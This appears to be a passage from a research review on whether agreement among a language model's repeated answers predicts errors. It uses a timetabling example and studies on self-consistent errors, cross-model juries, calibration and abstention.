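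An open-ended format doesn't guarantee a useful signal either. In the course experiment, GPT-4.1 mini got almost no AIME problems right, so there were few right answers to distinguish from wrong ones by agreement. MATH-500 is much easier than GPQA for these models, so some of the difference in Althoubi's scores may come from difficulty.

None of these tests used a problem in which many parts constrain one another as they do in a timetable, so the hit rates above may not apply to timetables. A complete timetable is closer to an open-ended maths answer than to a four-option multiple-choice answer, which is a reason to expect more disagreement among a model's answers when it gets the timetable wrong.

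### Number of samples and temperature

A rule that warns at any disagreement will warn more often as the number of samples grows. If a model gives its most common answer 95% of the time, at least one of five samples will differ from that answer in about 23% of cases, and at least one of fifty in about 92%. Warning only when the most common answer's share of the samples falls below a cutoff avoids this problem, but small samples give an imprecise estimate of that share. When the true share is 50%, the share in ten samples is typically off by about 16 percentage points, and the share in fifty by about 7.

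Bahuguna had 64 samples per question, so the weak results for his two models can't be due to a shortage.

The best cutoff also depends on the temperature. Samples usually agree more at a lower temperature, so a warning set for agreement below 75% may go off at temperature 1 but not at 0.5, even though the model has no more information about the question. Althoubi sampled at temperature 0.6, and Bahuguna and Arana and colleagues sampled at 0.7. Their results don't show at which temperature agreement best separates right answers from wrong ones. A user who changes the temperature should choose the cutoff again, using questions with known answers.

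### Stronger and newer models

Better models make fewer errors, but the remaining errors may be harder to detect. In Arana and colleagues' test, AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.80 for three of the models but only 0.64 for GPT-4o, the most accurate one. GPT-4o made so few errors that its true AUROC could be anywhere from 0.51 to 0.77. In the follow-up on Claude models, agreement correlated most strongly with correctness for the middle model, Sonnet 4.6 (0.74), compared with 0.29 for Haiku 4.5 and 0.44 for Opus 4.7.

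Voting also corrects some of the errors that disagreement would have flagged. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports five samples from GPT-5 on each of 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. The first sample was wrong on about 28 questions, and the vote corrected 18 of them. On the questions that the vote still got wrong, all five samples typically gave the same wrong answer. Disagreement was therefore a good warning of errors in a single answer but a poor one of errors in the vote.

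*Same Scores, Different Decisions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the most recent models covered here on whether a contract supports a statement, contradicts it or doesn't mention it. Each model judged 30 statements twelve times, three times in each of four request formats. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave the same answer all twelve times on 28 statements, and six of those answers were wrong, which made 72 wrong responses. It gave another 13 wrong responses on the two statements where its answers varied. A warning at any disagreement would therefore have missed 72 of the 85 wrong responses, or 85%.

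Three other models judged a further 93 statements. The rates below count individual responses, with a warning on any statement where the twelve responses didn't all match:

| Model | Unanimous answers that were right | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 86% | 39% | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 89% | 57% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92% | 58% | 11% |

Each model's responses to the flagged statements were right only 50% to 56% of the time. Disagreement was clearly useful for predicting these models' errors, although around half of the wrong responses were to statements it did not flag.

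Much of that disagreement came from changing the request. In a separate comparison on the original 30 statements, Zhang and colleagues sent some models the identical request twelve times. Gemini 3.5 Flash never changed its answer, and it was wrong on five statements. Sonnet 5 was also wrong on five statements every time. Its answers varied on only one other statement, and nine of those twelve answers were right. For these two models, repeating the request revealed none of the ten errors and raised one false alarm. When the format varied, Sonnet's answers disagreed on seven statements, and it gave the same wrong answer every time on only one. GPT-5.6 Terra disagreed with itself on six statements even when the request stayed the same, so results for one recent model don't necessarily hold for another.

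Bahuguna summarises a separate study of financial questions that had similar results. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered about nine in ten questions correctly, but in 60% of their errors, their answers were at least 80% consistent across rewordings of the question. A warning triggered by consistency below 80% would have caught only the other 40%.

### Sending scattered answers for checking

When answers are amounts, we can measure how far apart they are as well as how often they differ. For *A Black-Box Procedure for LLM Confidence in Critical Applications*, an engineer asked four models for the total playing time of a season in each of eight sports leagues. The models had to combine the number of games, the play-offs and the length of a game. Each model answered every question five times, in two separate runs. The spread within a set of five answers closely tracked their average accuracy,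 with an $R^2$ of 0.94, where 1 is a perfect straight-line fit.

Part of that fit is arithmetic, because one answer far from four correct ones both widens the spread and lowers the average accuracy. The largest exceptions came from the leagues with the least coverage online, where some models overestimated the number of games every time, so their answers were consistent but wrong. The engineer also had to switch off the models' memory of earlier chats because it made the repeated answers artificially similar.

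*Statistically Supported LLM Ingredient and Recipe Data Collection in Computational Nutrition* (Izzard, Eshkiki and Caraffini, 2026) describes a system that acts on disagreement. It asks GPT-5 mini for each fact about an ingredient five to twenty times. If the answers settle, the system stores a typical value. If they stay scattered, it searches the web, and if that fails, it passes the question to a person.

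For amounts, the system uses the median $\tilde{x}$ and the median distance of the answers from it, called the MAD. Its confidence score is

$$C = \frac{1}{1 + 1.4826 \cdot \text{MAD}/|\tilde{x}|}$$

and it accepts a value when $C$ is at least 0.9. Suppose five answers for the protein in 100 grams of chicken breast are 29, 30, 31, 32 and 280 grams. The median is 31 and the MAD is 1, so the score is 0.95 and the system accepts 31 despite the absurd fifth answer.

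Because the MAD is insensitive to a few stray values, it can also fail to reflect a real split between two answers. If three answers are 5 grams and two are 20, the MAD is zero and the score is 1, the same as for five matching answers. A system that relies on this score should also check how many answers agree.

In a test on 30 ingredients, the typical error in nutrient amounts was 10.1%, compared with 31.9% for a simpler method without the web search and later checks. The result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from flagging scattered answers. Izzard and colleagues also check each record as a whole. For example, the nutrients in a group must add up to the group's total, and an ingredient marked alcohol-free can't contain alcohol. These checks can catch a wrong value even when the model repeats it in every sample, because the value doesn't fit the rest of the record.

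## When do samples agree on a wrong answer?

Samples agree on a wrong answer when most runs contain the same mistake and few others. Other mistakes would make the answers differ, so a wrong consensus is more likely when the model handles the rest of the problem well.

### One shared misreading

Suppose a timetabling problem has five rules. A language model applies each of the first four correctly in 95% of runs. The fifth rule is that a practical class needs no fewer than two hours, but in 80% of runs the model applies it as no more than two. As in the earlier toy model, mistakes on different rules are independent, each rule can be misapplied in only one way, and each combination of mistakes gives a different answer.

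A run applies the first four rules correctly with probability $0.95^4$, or about 81%. The right answer therefore appears in 16% of runs, and the answer that results from the misreading alone appears in 65%. The other runs make at least one mistake in the first four rules and give many different answers.

Voting among more runs lowers accuracy. A single run is right 16% of the time, a vote among ten runs about 3% of the time, and a vote among forty less than 0.1% of the time. Disagreement gives little warning, because agreement falls below half in only about 8% of sets of ten runs.

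The result changes with the model's accuracy on the other four rules:

| Accuracy on each other rule | Right answer | Most common wrong answer | Chance that two wrong answers match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8% | 33% | 16% |
| 95% | 16% | 65% | 61% |
| 99% | 19% | 77% | 91% |

As the model improves on the other rules, it gives the right answer only slightly more often, while its wrong answers become nearly identical. Disagreement among answers can therefore give less warning of a systematic mistake when the model is more careful.

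### Errors repeated in every sample

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied the extreme case, where every sample agrees on a wrong answer. They took a model's greedy answer to a question and drew fifteen more samples at temperature 0.5. They called a wrong greedy answer a self-consistent error if all fifteen samples had the same meaning, and an inconsistent error otherwise.

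This definition is strict. The misreading in the timetable example would appear in all fifteen samples only about once in 600 attempts. A model must give the same wrong answer about 95% of the time to have an even chance of meeting the definition, so many mistakes that would easily win a vote are classed as inconsistent.

The team tested nine models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on short science (SciQ) and trivia (TriviaQA) questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but their self-consistent errors were about as common or slightly more common. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' mistakes.

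The researchers then compared ways of detecting the two kinds of error. These are the AUROC scores for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, where 0.5 is no better than chance:

| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal states | 0.92 | 0.79 |

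Across four models and both sets of questions, semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on inconsistent errors and between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent ones.

The fall in semantic entropy's score is partly built into the definition of a self-consistent error. Errors count as self-consistent only if their samples match, so they have almost no entropy. Correct answers sometimes vary a little, which gives them slightly higher entropy than the errors and can push the score below chance. The other three methods don't compare samples, so their lower scores are stronger evidence that these errors are hard to detect.

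### The same model with reasoning on and off

Models that reason in writing usually make fewer mistakes. Althoubi tested whether their remaining mistakes are also more alike, using Qwen3, which lets users switch reasoning on or off without changing the model's parameters. Differences in size or training therefore can't explain any difference between the two modes.

The test used two sizes of Qwen3, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, and 1,171 problems from MATH-500, AIME, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and AMC, another maths competition with open-ended answers. Each model answered every problem eight times in each setting. Including four other open models, there were 74,944 samples, half of them from the Qwen3 comparisons.

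If a problem has $n$ wrong samples and $n_a$ of them give the wrong answer $a$, its collision index (the chance that two wrong samples match) is

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

If six of eight samples are wrong and give 15, 15, 15, 16, 16 and 17, the index is $(6+2+0)/30$, or 27%. The average index was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons:

| Benchmark | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
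|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 38% | 51% | 30% | 49% |
| AIME | 14% | 26% | 10% | 19% |
| AMC | 22% | 25% | 16% | 59% |
| GPQA | 65% | 77% | 61% | 74% |
| MMLU-Pro | 60% | 75% | 59% | 77% |

If reasoning made no difference, all ten comparisons would show a rise by chance about once in a thousand tries. But that figure assumes the comparisons are independent, and these come from two related models answering the same problems. Only six of the ten differences are clearly above zero individually.

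The index also covers only problems with at least two wrong samples. On MATH-500, the smaller model had 117 such problems without reasoning and 25 with it, and the 25 may have been unusually hard. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on problems with at least two wrong samples in both settings. The index rose in all nine comparisons with enough problems, by a median of 12 percentage points, compared with 13 in the original comparison. The maths comparisons had only 12 to 28 problems each.

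On the open-ended benchmarks, the models also gave 43% to 65% as many distinct answers with reasoning as without it. This result is less convincing, because a model that is right more often will give fewer distinct answers even if its mistakes are just as varied.

Reasoning may remove careless slips and leave systematic mistakes, as in the last row of the timetable table. That would explain a higher collision index, but the comparison doesn't show which mistakes reasoning removed.

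### What the repeated mistakes cost

Voting should be less useful when wrong answers are more alike, but this matters mainly on problems where fewer than half the samples are right. Reasoning reduced the share of such problems in all ten comparisons, from 37% to 14% on average. For the 8B model, the share fell from 80% to 17% on AIME, but only from 47% to 34% on GPQA.

On MATH-500, voting among eight samples raised accuracy by 1.1 percentage points for the four reasoning models and by 3.5 points for the other four. The reasoning models had less room to improve, and both groups achieved about a quarter of the possible improvement.

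Agreement among samples predicted correctness somewhat less well when reasoning was on. On the four benchmarks other than MATH-500, taken together, its AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.81 for the smaller Qwen3 model and from 0.89 to 0.83 for the larger. Results on individual benchmarks were mixed.

Weighting votes by the model's confidence didn't help either. Althoubi tried 280 combinations of weighting method, model and benchmark, and none was significantly better than a plain vote. For the 8B model, a high probability on the final answer was associated with correct answers when reasoning was off, but with wrong answers when reasoning was on. A reasoning model's working may already have committed it to an answer, right or wrong, before it writes that answer.

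### Why longer reasoning can still go with more scatter

Hägele and colleagues found that errors were less consistent from run to run when models reasoned for longer. They left reasoning on and sorted questions and runs by how much the model happened to write, whereas Althoubi compared reasoning with no reasoning. The two results may therefore not conflict, even though they seem to.

Setting a larger reasoning budget instead is closer to Althoubi's switch. When they did this, the share of error due to variance fell slightly for most models, so the two studies broadly agree on that comparison.

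They also measured different quantities. The variance share counts changes between right and wrong answers, while the collision index is calculated only from the wrong ones. If a model is right in half its runs and makes the same mistake in the other half, its collision index is 100%, but half of its error comes from variance.

The effect may also reverse if reasoning goes on too long. Althoubi cites an experiment in which researchers forced a model to keep reasoning past its usual stopping point, and its answers became more spread out and less accurate.

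### How much a fixed preference explains

In the timetable example, the model has a fixed preference for one wrong answer, which it gives in 65% of runs no matter who asks or how often. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the observed agreement on wrong answers such a preference can explain.

They used several batches of samples for each question. They set aside one batch whose most common answer was wrong, then used the other batches to estimate how often the model was right and how its wrong answers were divided. From these shares they simulated new batches, drawing every answer independently, and kept those in which a wrong answer won. Their measure reduces to

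$$\phi = \frac{\text{average agreement in the simulated batches}}{\text{average agreement in the real batches}}$$

If $\phi$ is 100%, a fixed preference for each question explains all the agreement. If $\phi$ is lower, the real samples agreed more than the preference predicts, and $1-\phi$ is the share of the agreement that the preference doesn't explain.

| Models | GPQA | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 family | 81–93% | 59–78% |
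| Five open models | 100–101% | 101–106% |

For the open models (Qwen and Gemma), a fixed preference explained essentially everything. The values above 100% arise because the researchers had to estimate each preference from a few batches. The same method overshot by about as much on simulated data with a known fixed preference.

The GPT-4.1 models' samples still agreed on some wrong answers, but the cause is unclear. These answers came from the graduate course described earlier, whose members wrote their own prompts, while Zhang and colleagues collected the open models' answers themselves using a single procedure. The difference between the two groups could therefore come from the type of model, the way the answers were collected, or both.

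Different prompts could produce such a remainder, although the data can't show that they did. Suppose half the prompts lead a model to answer 15 every time and the other half lead it to answer 16. Each prompt's batch then agrees completely. But a simulation that draws from the pooled answers splits almost evenly, so with batches of fifty its agreement is only about 56%. When Zhang and colleagues allowed preferences to vary between batches, their simulation produced even more agreement on AIME than the real data contained.

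Accuracy alone doesn't explain the difference between the two groups. Qwen3.5-122B was right in 22% of its AIME samples, which is within the GPT-4.1 family's range of 12% to 38%, but its $\phi$ was 104%. The method also doesn't show where a preference comes from, which could be a common misconception in the training data or a misleading phrase in the question.

For GPT-4.1 mini, the most common answer changed between two batches on the same question in 40% of cases on GPQA and 82% on AIME. On GPQA, it changed in 17% of cases even when agreement within a batch was at least 98%. Even an answer with high agreement under one prompt may therefore change under another, and repeating the same prompt wouldn't reveal this.

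### Do different models make the same mistakes?

A second model helps if it doesn't share the first one's misreading. Suppose three other models also apply the first four timetable rules correctly 95% of the time but misread the fifth in only 10% of runs. Each gives the right answer 73% of the time, and together they usually outvote the first model. If they misread the rule as often as the first model, they only add votes for the wrong answer.

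Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. They used this difference to improve detection by adding a second model's internal states to the classifier. This raised its score on Llama-3.1-8B's self-consistent errors on SciQ from 0.79 to 0.87.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), a much larger comparison, found more overlap. It covered 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from one leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third for random choices. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

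The two studies measured overlap differently. If the second model answered correctly, Tan and colleagues counted the question as having no overlap, while Kim and colleagues left it out. Tan and colleagues also used open questions and required both models to repeat the error in every sample.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. A Google model and a Writer model chose the same wrong option on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Using models with different names therefore doesn't guarantee independent answers.

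Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a similar pattern among critics, which are model calls that judge or review existing answers. Each critic had to pick the better of two responses. If $n$ critics have an average error correlation of $\bar\rho$, they provide as much evidence about the average error rate as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

independent critics. Ten critics, built from five open models with two prompts each, had a correlation of 0.21 and were worth about 3.5 independent ones.

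GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three companies and were right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent critics. Combining six leading models with five weaker ones raised the figure to 3.8, because the two groups made different mistakes.

More independent evidence didn't always make the vote more accurate. The mixed group's majority was right 91.5% of the time on one dataset, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone, but it did better on another, at 71.3% against 68.0%. These results may not carry over to solving problems, because the critics chose between only two responses, so any two that were both wrong necessarily agreed.

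### Using other models to detect a wrong consensus

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, turned the comparison between models into a warning. They compute how similar in meaning a model's answers are to each other, $\bar{s}_{\text{own}}$, and to the answers of other models, $\bar{s}_{\text{other}}$. Three scores follow:

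$$A = 1-\bar{s}_{\text{own}}, \qquad T = 1-\bar{s}_{\text{other}}, \qquad E = T-A$$

$A$ is the disagreement among the model's own answers, $E$ is the extra disagreement with other models' answers, and $T$ is the total. If a model always answers 15 and the others give unrelated answers, $A$ is zero but $T$ is close to one.

The team tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks. They computed $T$ from two answers per model and $A$ from ten answers by a single model, so both measures used ten answers. Averaged over the five models, $T$ predicted errors better than $A$ on every task. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, the AUROC of $T$ was 0.15 higher than that of $A$. Even among the 5% of answers with the least self-disagreement, wrong answers had a higher $E$ than right ones.

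The method also helped with larger models on short factual questions. The score rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o, but only from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Hamidieh says in MIT News' *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* that choosing models from different companies worked better than several more complex approaches.

The gain was small on GSM8K, the only set of maths problems among the main tasks. If the models declined the 10% of questions with the highest scores, 54.0% of the remaining answers were right when the score was $A$ and 53.3% when it was $T$. Comparing models works best when they phrase the right answer alike but make different mistakes. It misses errors that all the models share, and it can give false alarms when several answers are valid or when the first model is right and the others are wrong.

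### A jury of models

Other models can also correct an answer. In *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026), four models from different companies (Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5) each solved a problem once without seeing one another's work. The jury then picked one of twelve candidate solutions by Qwen3-235B whose answer had the most support among the four models.

Liu compared the jury with four reward models, which are models trained to score solutions. All of them chose from the same twelve candidates:

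| Method of choosing | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote among the twelve candidates | 95.2% | 36.7% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Best reward model on each benchmark | 95.6% | 56.7% | 36.7% | 32.3% |
| Jury | 96.6% | 56.7% | 40.0% | 35.9% |
| Perfect choice | 98.6% | 56.7% | 43.3% | 53.0% |

The jury did at least as well as every reward model, but its lead over the strongest one was not statistically significant on MATH-500 or GPQA. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, and the jury's lead on AIME 2025 was one problem. The GPQA scores are oddly low. In Althoubi's test, the much smaller Qwen3-32B was right 57% of the time without reasoning, so Liu's grading may have rejected some correct answers.

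Liu attributes the jury's success to its models making more varied mistakes. The average correlation between errors was 0.68 for repeated samples of one model, 0.52 for different Qwen models and 0.47 for models from different companies. On AIME 2024, a vote among 32 samples from Qwen3-235B was right 43% of the time, while a vote with one answer from each of the four models was right 70% of the time.

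Some of that gap comes from stronger models on the jury, since removing Qwen raised accuracy to 77%. For a fairer comparison, Liu resampled each of the four models in turn and averaged the results. Mixing the models still helped by 12 to 17 percentage points on AIME 2024, but made little difference on AIME 2025 and GPQA.

A jury can also reach a wrong consensus. Liu estimates how often with

$$\text{Floor} = s^M\,\mathbb{E}\big[(1-p)^M\big]$$

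where $M$ is the number of models, $p$ is the chance that a model is right on a given problem, and $s$ is the chance that a model, when wrong, makes the shared mistake. The average is over problems. If four models are all wrong, they make the same mistake 6% of the time when $s$ is 0.5, but 66% of the time when $s$ is 0.9.

In the experiments, all four models never gave the same wrong answer on the 60 AIME problems, but they did on 0.4% of MATH-500, 3% of GPQA and 14% of MMLU-Pro. When all four agreed, they were right 99.5% of the time on MATH-500, but only 77% on GPQA and 70% on MMLU-Pro.

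Liu examined the six unanimous errors on GPQA. Two were correct answers in a form that the grader didn't recognise. In another, the models gave an energy per mole where the official answer was per gram, which is arguably a matter of convention. A problem about a synchrocyclotron, a type of particle accelerator, is closer to the timetable example. All four models made the same assumption about how the particles gain energy, so they all answered 2,500 revolutions instead of the official 3,536, and nothing in their answers revealed the assumption.

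### Dispersion as a fail-safe

Given these results, dispersion cannot be called fail-safe without qualification, because self-consistent errors produce no disagreement. An organisation that accepts every answer with high agreement will accept these errors too.

More parts make a wrong consensus less likely, unless the model is very accurate on each one. If the timetable has forty other rules instead of four, and the model is 95% accurate on each, the answer whose only error is the misreading appears in 10% of runs. At 99% accuracy, it appears in 54% of runs and the right answer in 13%. Disagreement is therefore a better warning when a problem is far beyond the model's ability than when the model can solve everything except one part.

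A school that switches to a better model would have to retest its agreement threshold, because a larger share of the remaining mistakes may pass it.

Comparing different models also helps catch mistakes that only one of them makes, but models that share an assumption can still agree on a wrong answer. A program that checks the finished timetable against the school's rules doesn't depend on agreement. It can catch the misread rule even if every model makes the same mistake, provided that whoever wrote the check read the rule correctly.

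## Do models recognise problems they cannot solve reliably?

A user can draw ten answers and compare them, but it would take less computation if the model reported that a problem was too hard. Given the school's timetable, a model might state a confidence that matches how often it is right, predict before starting that it will fail, report halfway through that the classes no longer fit, or decline to give a timetable. In recent tests, models could usually tell harder problems from easier ones to some extent, but they overestimated how many they could solve, and some became more confident while they were failing.

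### Stated confidence on hard questions

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Calibration is different from the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. A model that gives every answer 50% confidence and is right half the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. A badly calibrated model can still rank its answers perfectly, for example if it gives all its right answers 99% confidence and all its wrong ones 95%.

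The best-known figures on calibration come from Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a leaderboard for 2,500 very hard questions by nearly 1,000 experts. Each model gives an answer and a confidence. Scale Labs then computes a calibration error, which in its usual form groups answers with similar confidence. If group $b$ holds $n_b$ of the $N$ answers, the error is

$$\sqrt{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,(\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b)^2}$$

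Suppose a model gives 90% confidence on each of 60 questions and gets 30 right, then gives 50% confidence on each of another 40 and gets 20 right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 40 points in the first group and zero in the second, so the root-mean-square calibration error, weighted by group size, is 31%.

When the benchmark came out, every model tested had an error above 80% and an accuracy below 10%. By late November 2026, the top model on the leaderboard was right 54.8% of the time and had an error of 39%. Four other models show how loosely accuracy and calibration go together:

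| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 40.6% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47% |

A model that claimed 97% confidence on every question and got 46% of them right would have the same calibration error as Gemini. The second-place model had almost the same accuracy as Gemini, 46.5%, but a calibration error of only 20%, the lowest on the leaderboard. Its average confidence was at most about 67%, because the gap between average confidence and accuracy can't exceed the calibration error.

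These errors are probably larger than they would be on ordinary questions. Scale Labs and its partner, the Center for AI Safety, accepted only questions that several leading models of the time had answered incorrectly, which favours questions that look easier than they are.

Recent models are also overconfident when they are usually right. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested agents on answering questions and had them rate their confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-5.6 Sol gave 123 answers with a confidence of at least 90, averaging 98.5, but only 83% of them were right. When the evidence was harder to find, it gave 118 answers with a confidence of at least 90 and five below that. Four of those five were wrong, but so were 22 of the 118, so a user who checked only answers below 90 would have caught 4 of 26 errors. Anthropic's Fable 5 separated its answers more by confidence.

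*ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared models by Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, where lower is better. A model that always states 50% confidence scores 0.25 on the standard version. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, while the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than some models from the previous generation. GPT-5 scored 0.141 with low reasoning effort, 0.117 with the standard setting and 0.121 with high effort, so raising effort above the standard setting didn't help. A more accurate model can get a better Brier score even if its calibration hasn't improved, which may explain part of larger models' advantage.

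Strong models in *ConfidenceBench* were underconfident on questions whose answers nobody could know. They stated 25%, the lowest confidence allowed, although their guesses were right more often than that. They evidently recognised that information was missing. A problem with interacting parts is harder to recognise this way, because the question may contain all the information the model needs.

### Predicting failure before starting

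A forecast would be most useful before the model starts work, because it could prevent a wasted attempt. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chance of success on each of 1,140 short Python tasks. They tested separately which tasks each model could do. They switched reasoning off because a model could otherwise have solved the task before giving its forecast.

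Barkan and colleagues found that every model they tested overestimated how many tasks it would solve. Most were still better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. Overconfidence fell steadily from weaker to stronger Claude models, but they found no such trend for GPT or Llama.

They also tested whether models act sensibly on their forecasts. In a simulated business, a model was offered nine tasks in a row, earning \$1 for each accepted task it completed and losing \$1 for each it failed. The researchers chose tasks so that the model could do about half of them, which meant that accepting every offer would earn nothing on average.

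Even a modest ability to rank tasks helps here. Suppose a model can do five of ten tasks and declines the five it is least sure of. If it would have failed three of those, it succeeds on three of the tasks it accepts, fails on two and earns \$1. But an overconfident model accepts nearly everything, so it gains nothing from its ranking.

Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures to accept less work. By the fifth offer it was accepting about half, and its profit rose, although it had become no better at ranking the tasks. GPT-4.1 kept accepting at almost the same rate and made about zero profit. All the models made roughly rational decisions given their own estimates, so the problem was the estimates, which remained overconfident even after repeated failures.

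*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) reports a similar result for a much newer model, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, on 100 conjectures in geometric analysis, a field that studies shapes with the tools of calculus. The model substantially overestimated its ability to resolve the conjectures, but its confidence still ranked them usefully. The researchers conclude that mathematicians could use such confidence to decide which problems on a list to try, but not yet to judge which ones the model is likely to resolve. Similarly, a school with several timetables to make could use a model's forecasts to choose which to give it first, but shouldn't take a forecast of 80% literally.

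A model may forecast its own success well without self-knowledge. In *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk* (2026), the open model gpt-oss-120b estimated its chance of solving a maths problem in one attempt, without working on the solution. The title presents such forecasts as successful, but the prompt also contained a difficulty score for the problem, and the model could have based its forecast on that. Two other models also forecast gpt-oss-120b's success. This helps test for self-knowledge, because if another model predicts failure equally well, the forecast reflects how hard the problem looks to any model.

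### Noticing failure during the work

A model might not recognise that a problem is beyond it until it has started work, for example when classes in a timetable begin to clash. Barkan and colleagues tested this on 499 program repairs from SWE-bench. These repairs are closer to problems with interacting parts than the short Python tasks are, since a change in one part of a program can break another. The models could use tools up to 70 times per task, and after each use they estimated their chance of eventually succeeding.

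For most of the ten models, the estimates did not improve as the models learned more about each task, although the researchers had expected them to. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became much less overconfident. The reasoning models did no better than the others, and some did worse.

During a task, the Sonnet models' ability to tell success from failure first improved and then fell below where it had started. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve and more slowly on tasks they went on to fail, so high confidence was a weaker sign of success late in a task than earlier. If the models had noticed that they were stuck, their confidence would have fallen on the tasks they failed.

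Several Sonnet models gave considerably better confidence estimates when they reflected on a finished answer. They may have had information about their failures that did not affect their earlier estimates. Asking for confidence only at the end would take advantage of this improvement, but by then the model has already done the work and may have taken irreversible actions.

The result fits Wang, Wen and colleagues' finding that evidence against the original error often appeared in failed agent runs, but agents rarely acted on it. However, the newest models in Barkan and colleagues' test were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, and later models may do better. The models also had to state their confidence as a number, but an agent that never does so might still respond to its doubts by rereading a file or running another test.

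### Declining to answer

Confidence protects a user only if something happens when it is low. The most recent figures on whether models decline come from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, whose AA-Omniscience benchmark contains factual questions on many topics. The firm's hallucination rate is the share of the questions a model didn't get right on which it guessed instead of declining. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), from October, and Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), from November, give these rates:

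| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

How often models guess varies widely, even among those released within months of each other, so strong models don't have to guess frequently. But newer releases don't always guess less, since GPT-6.2 Astra guessed more than GPT-6 Astra.

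The rate doesn't show how many right answers a model misses by declining questions. Out of 100 questions, Argon got about 48 right and 2 wrong, and declined 50. Carbon got about 58 right and 5 wrong, and declined 37. Many users would prefer Carbon, which had a higher rate but gave about ten more right answers and only about three more wrong ones.

This is a test of facts, and it may not predict what a model does with a timetable. A model that can't recall a date lacks one piece of information. With a timetable, it may have every piece and still combine them wrongly, and each step may look fine by itself. So a model could be very good at declining questions about facts it can't recall, yet never decline a timetabling problem it gets wrong.

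One comparison suggests that models that reason in writing notice fewer of their own limits. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared reasoning models from six families with versions of the same models that had only ordinary training to follow instructions. The ordinary versions were better at declining unanswerable questions than at answering answerable ones, mainly because of four of the six pairs. The reasoning models were relatively worse at declining. They also wrote at length on questions that had no answer, probably even more than on questions that had one. The researchers attribute these results to the training for reasoning, and they tested rewarding shorter reasoning as a remedy.

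Those questions were unanswerable because information was missing, as when a school asks for a timetable but doesn't say how many teachers it has. The right response is to point out what is missing. A timetable with forty rules does have an answer, but the model has reason to decline because it probably won't find it. Training a model to spot missing information wouldn't necessarily help it recognise when it is likely to fail in this way. Rewarding short reasoning might even do harm on such a problem if it discouraged the model from checking whether the parts fit together.

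### Whether confidence falls as parts are added

None of these results shows how a model's confidence changes when someone adds constraints to a problem and changes nothing else. Humanity's Last Exam mixes obscure knowledge with hard reasoning. SWE-bench tasks do have interacting parts, but they also differ in length, subject and the size of the program. Artificial Analysis also runs a version of Humanity's Last Exam that lets models decline to answer, but it uses only the multiple-choice questions, so models pick an answer rather than build one. There is therefore little evidence that models either overlook or recognise complexity itself.

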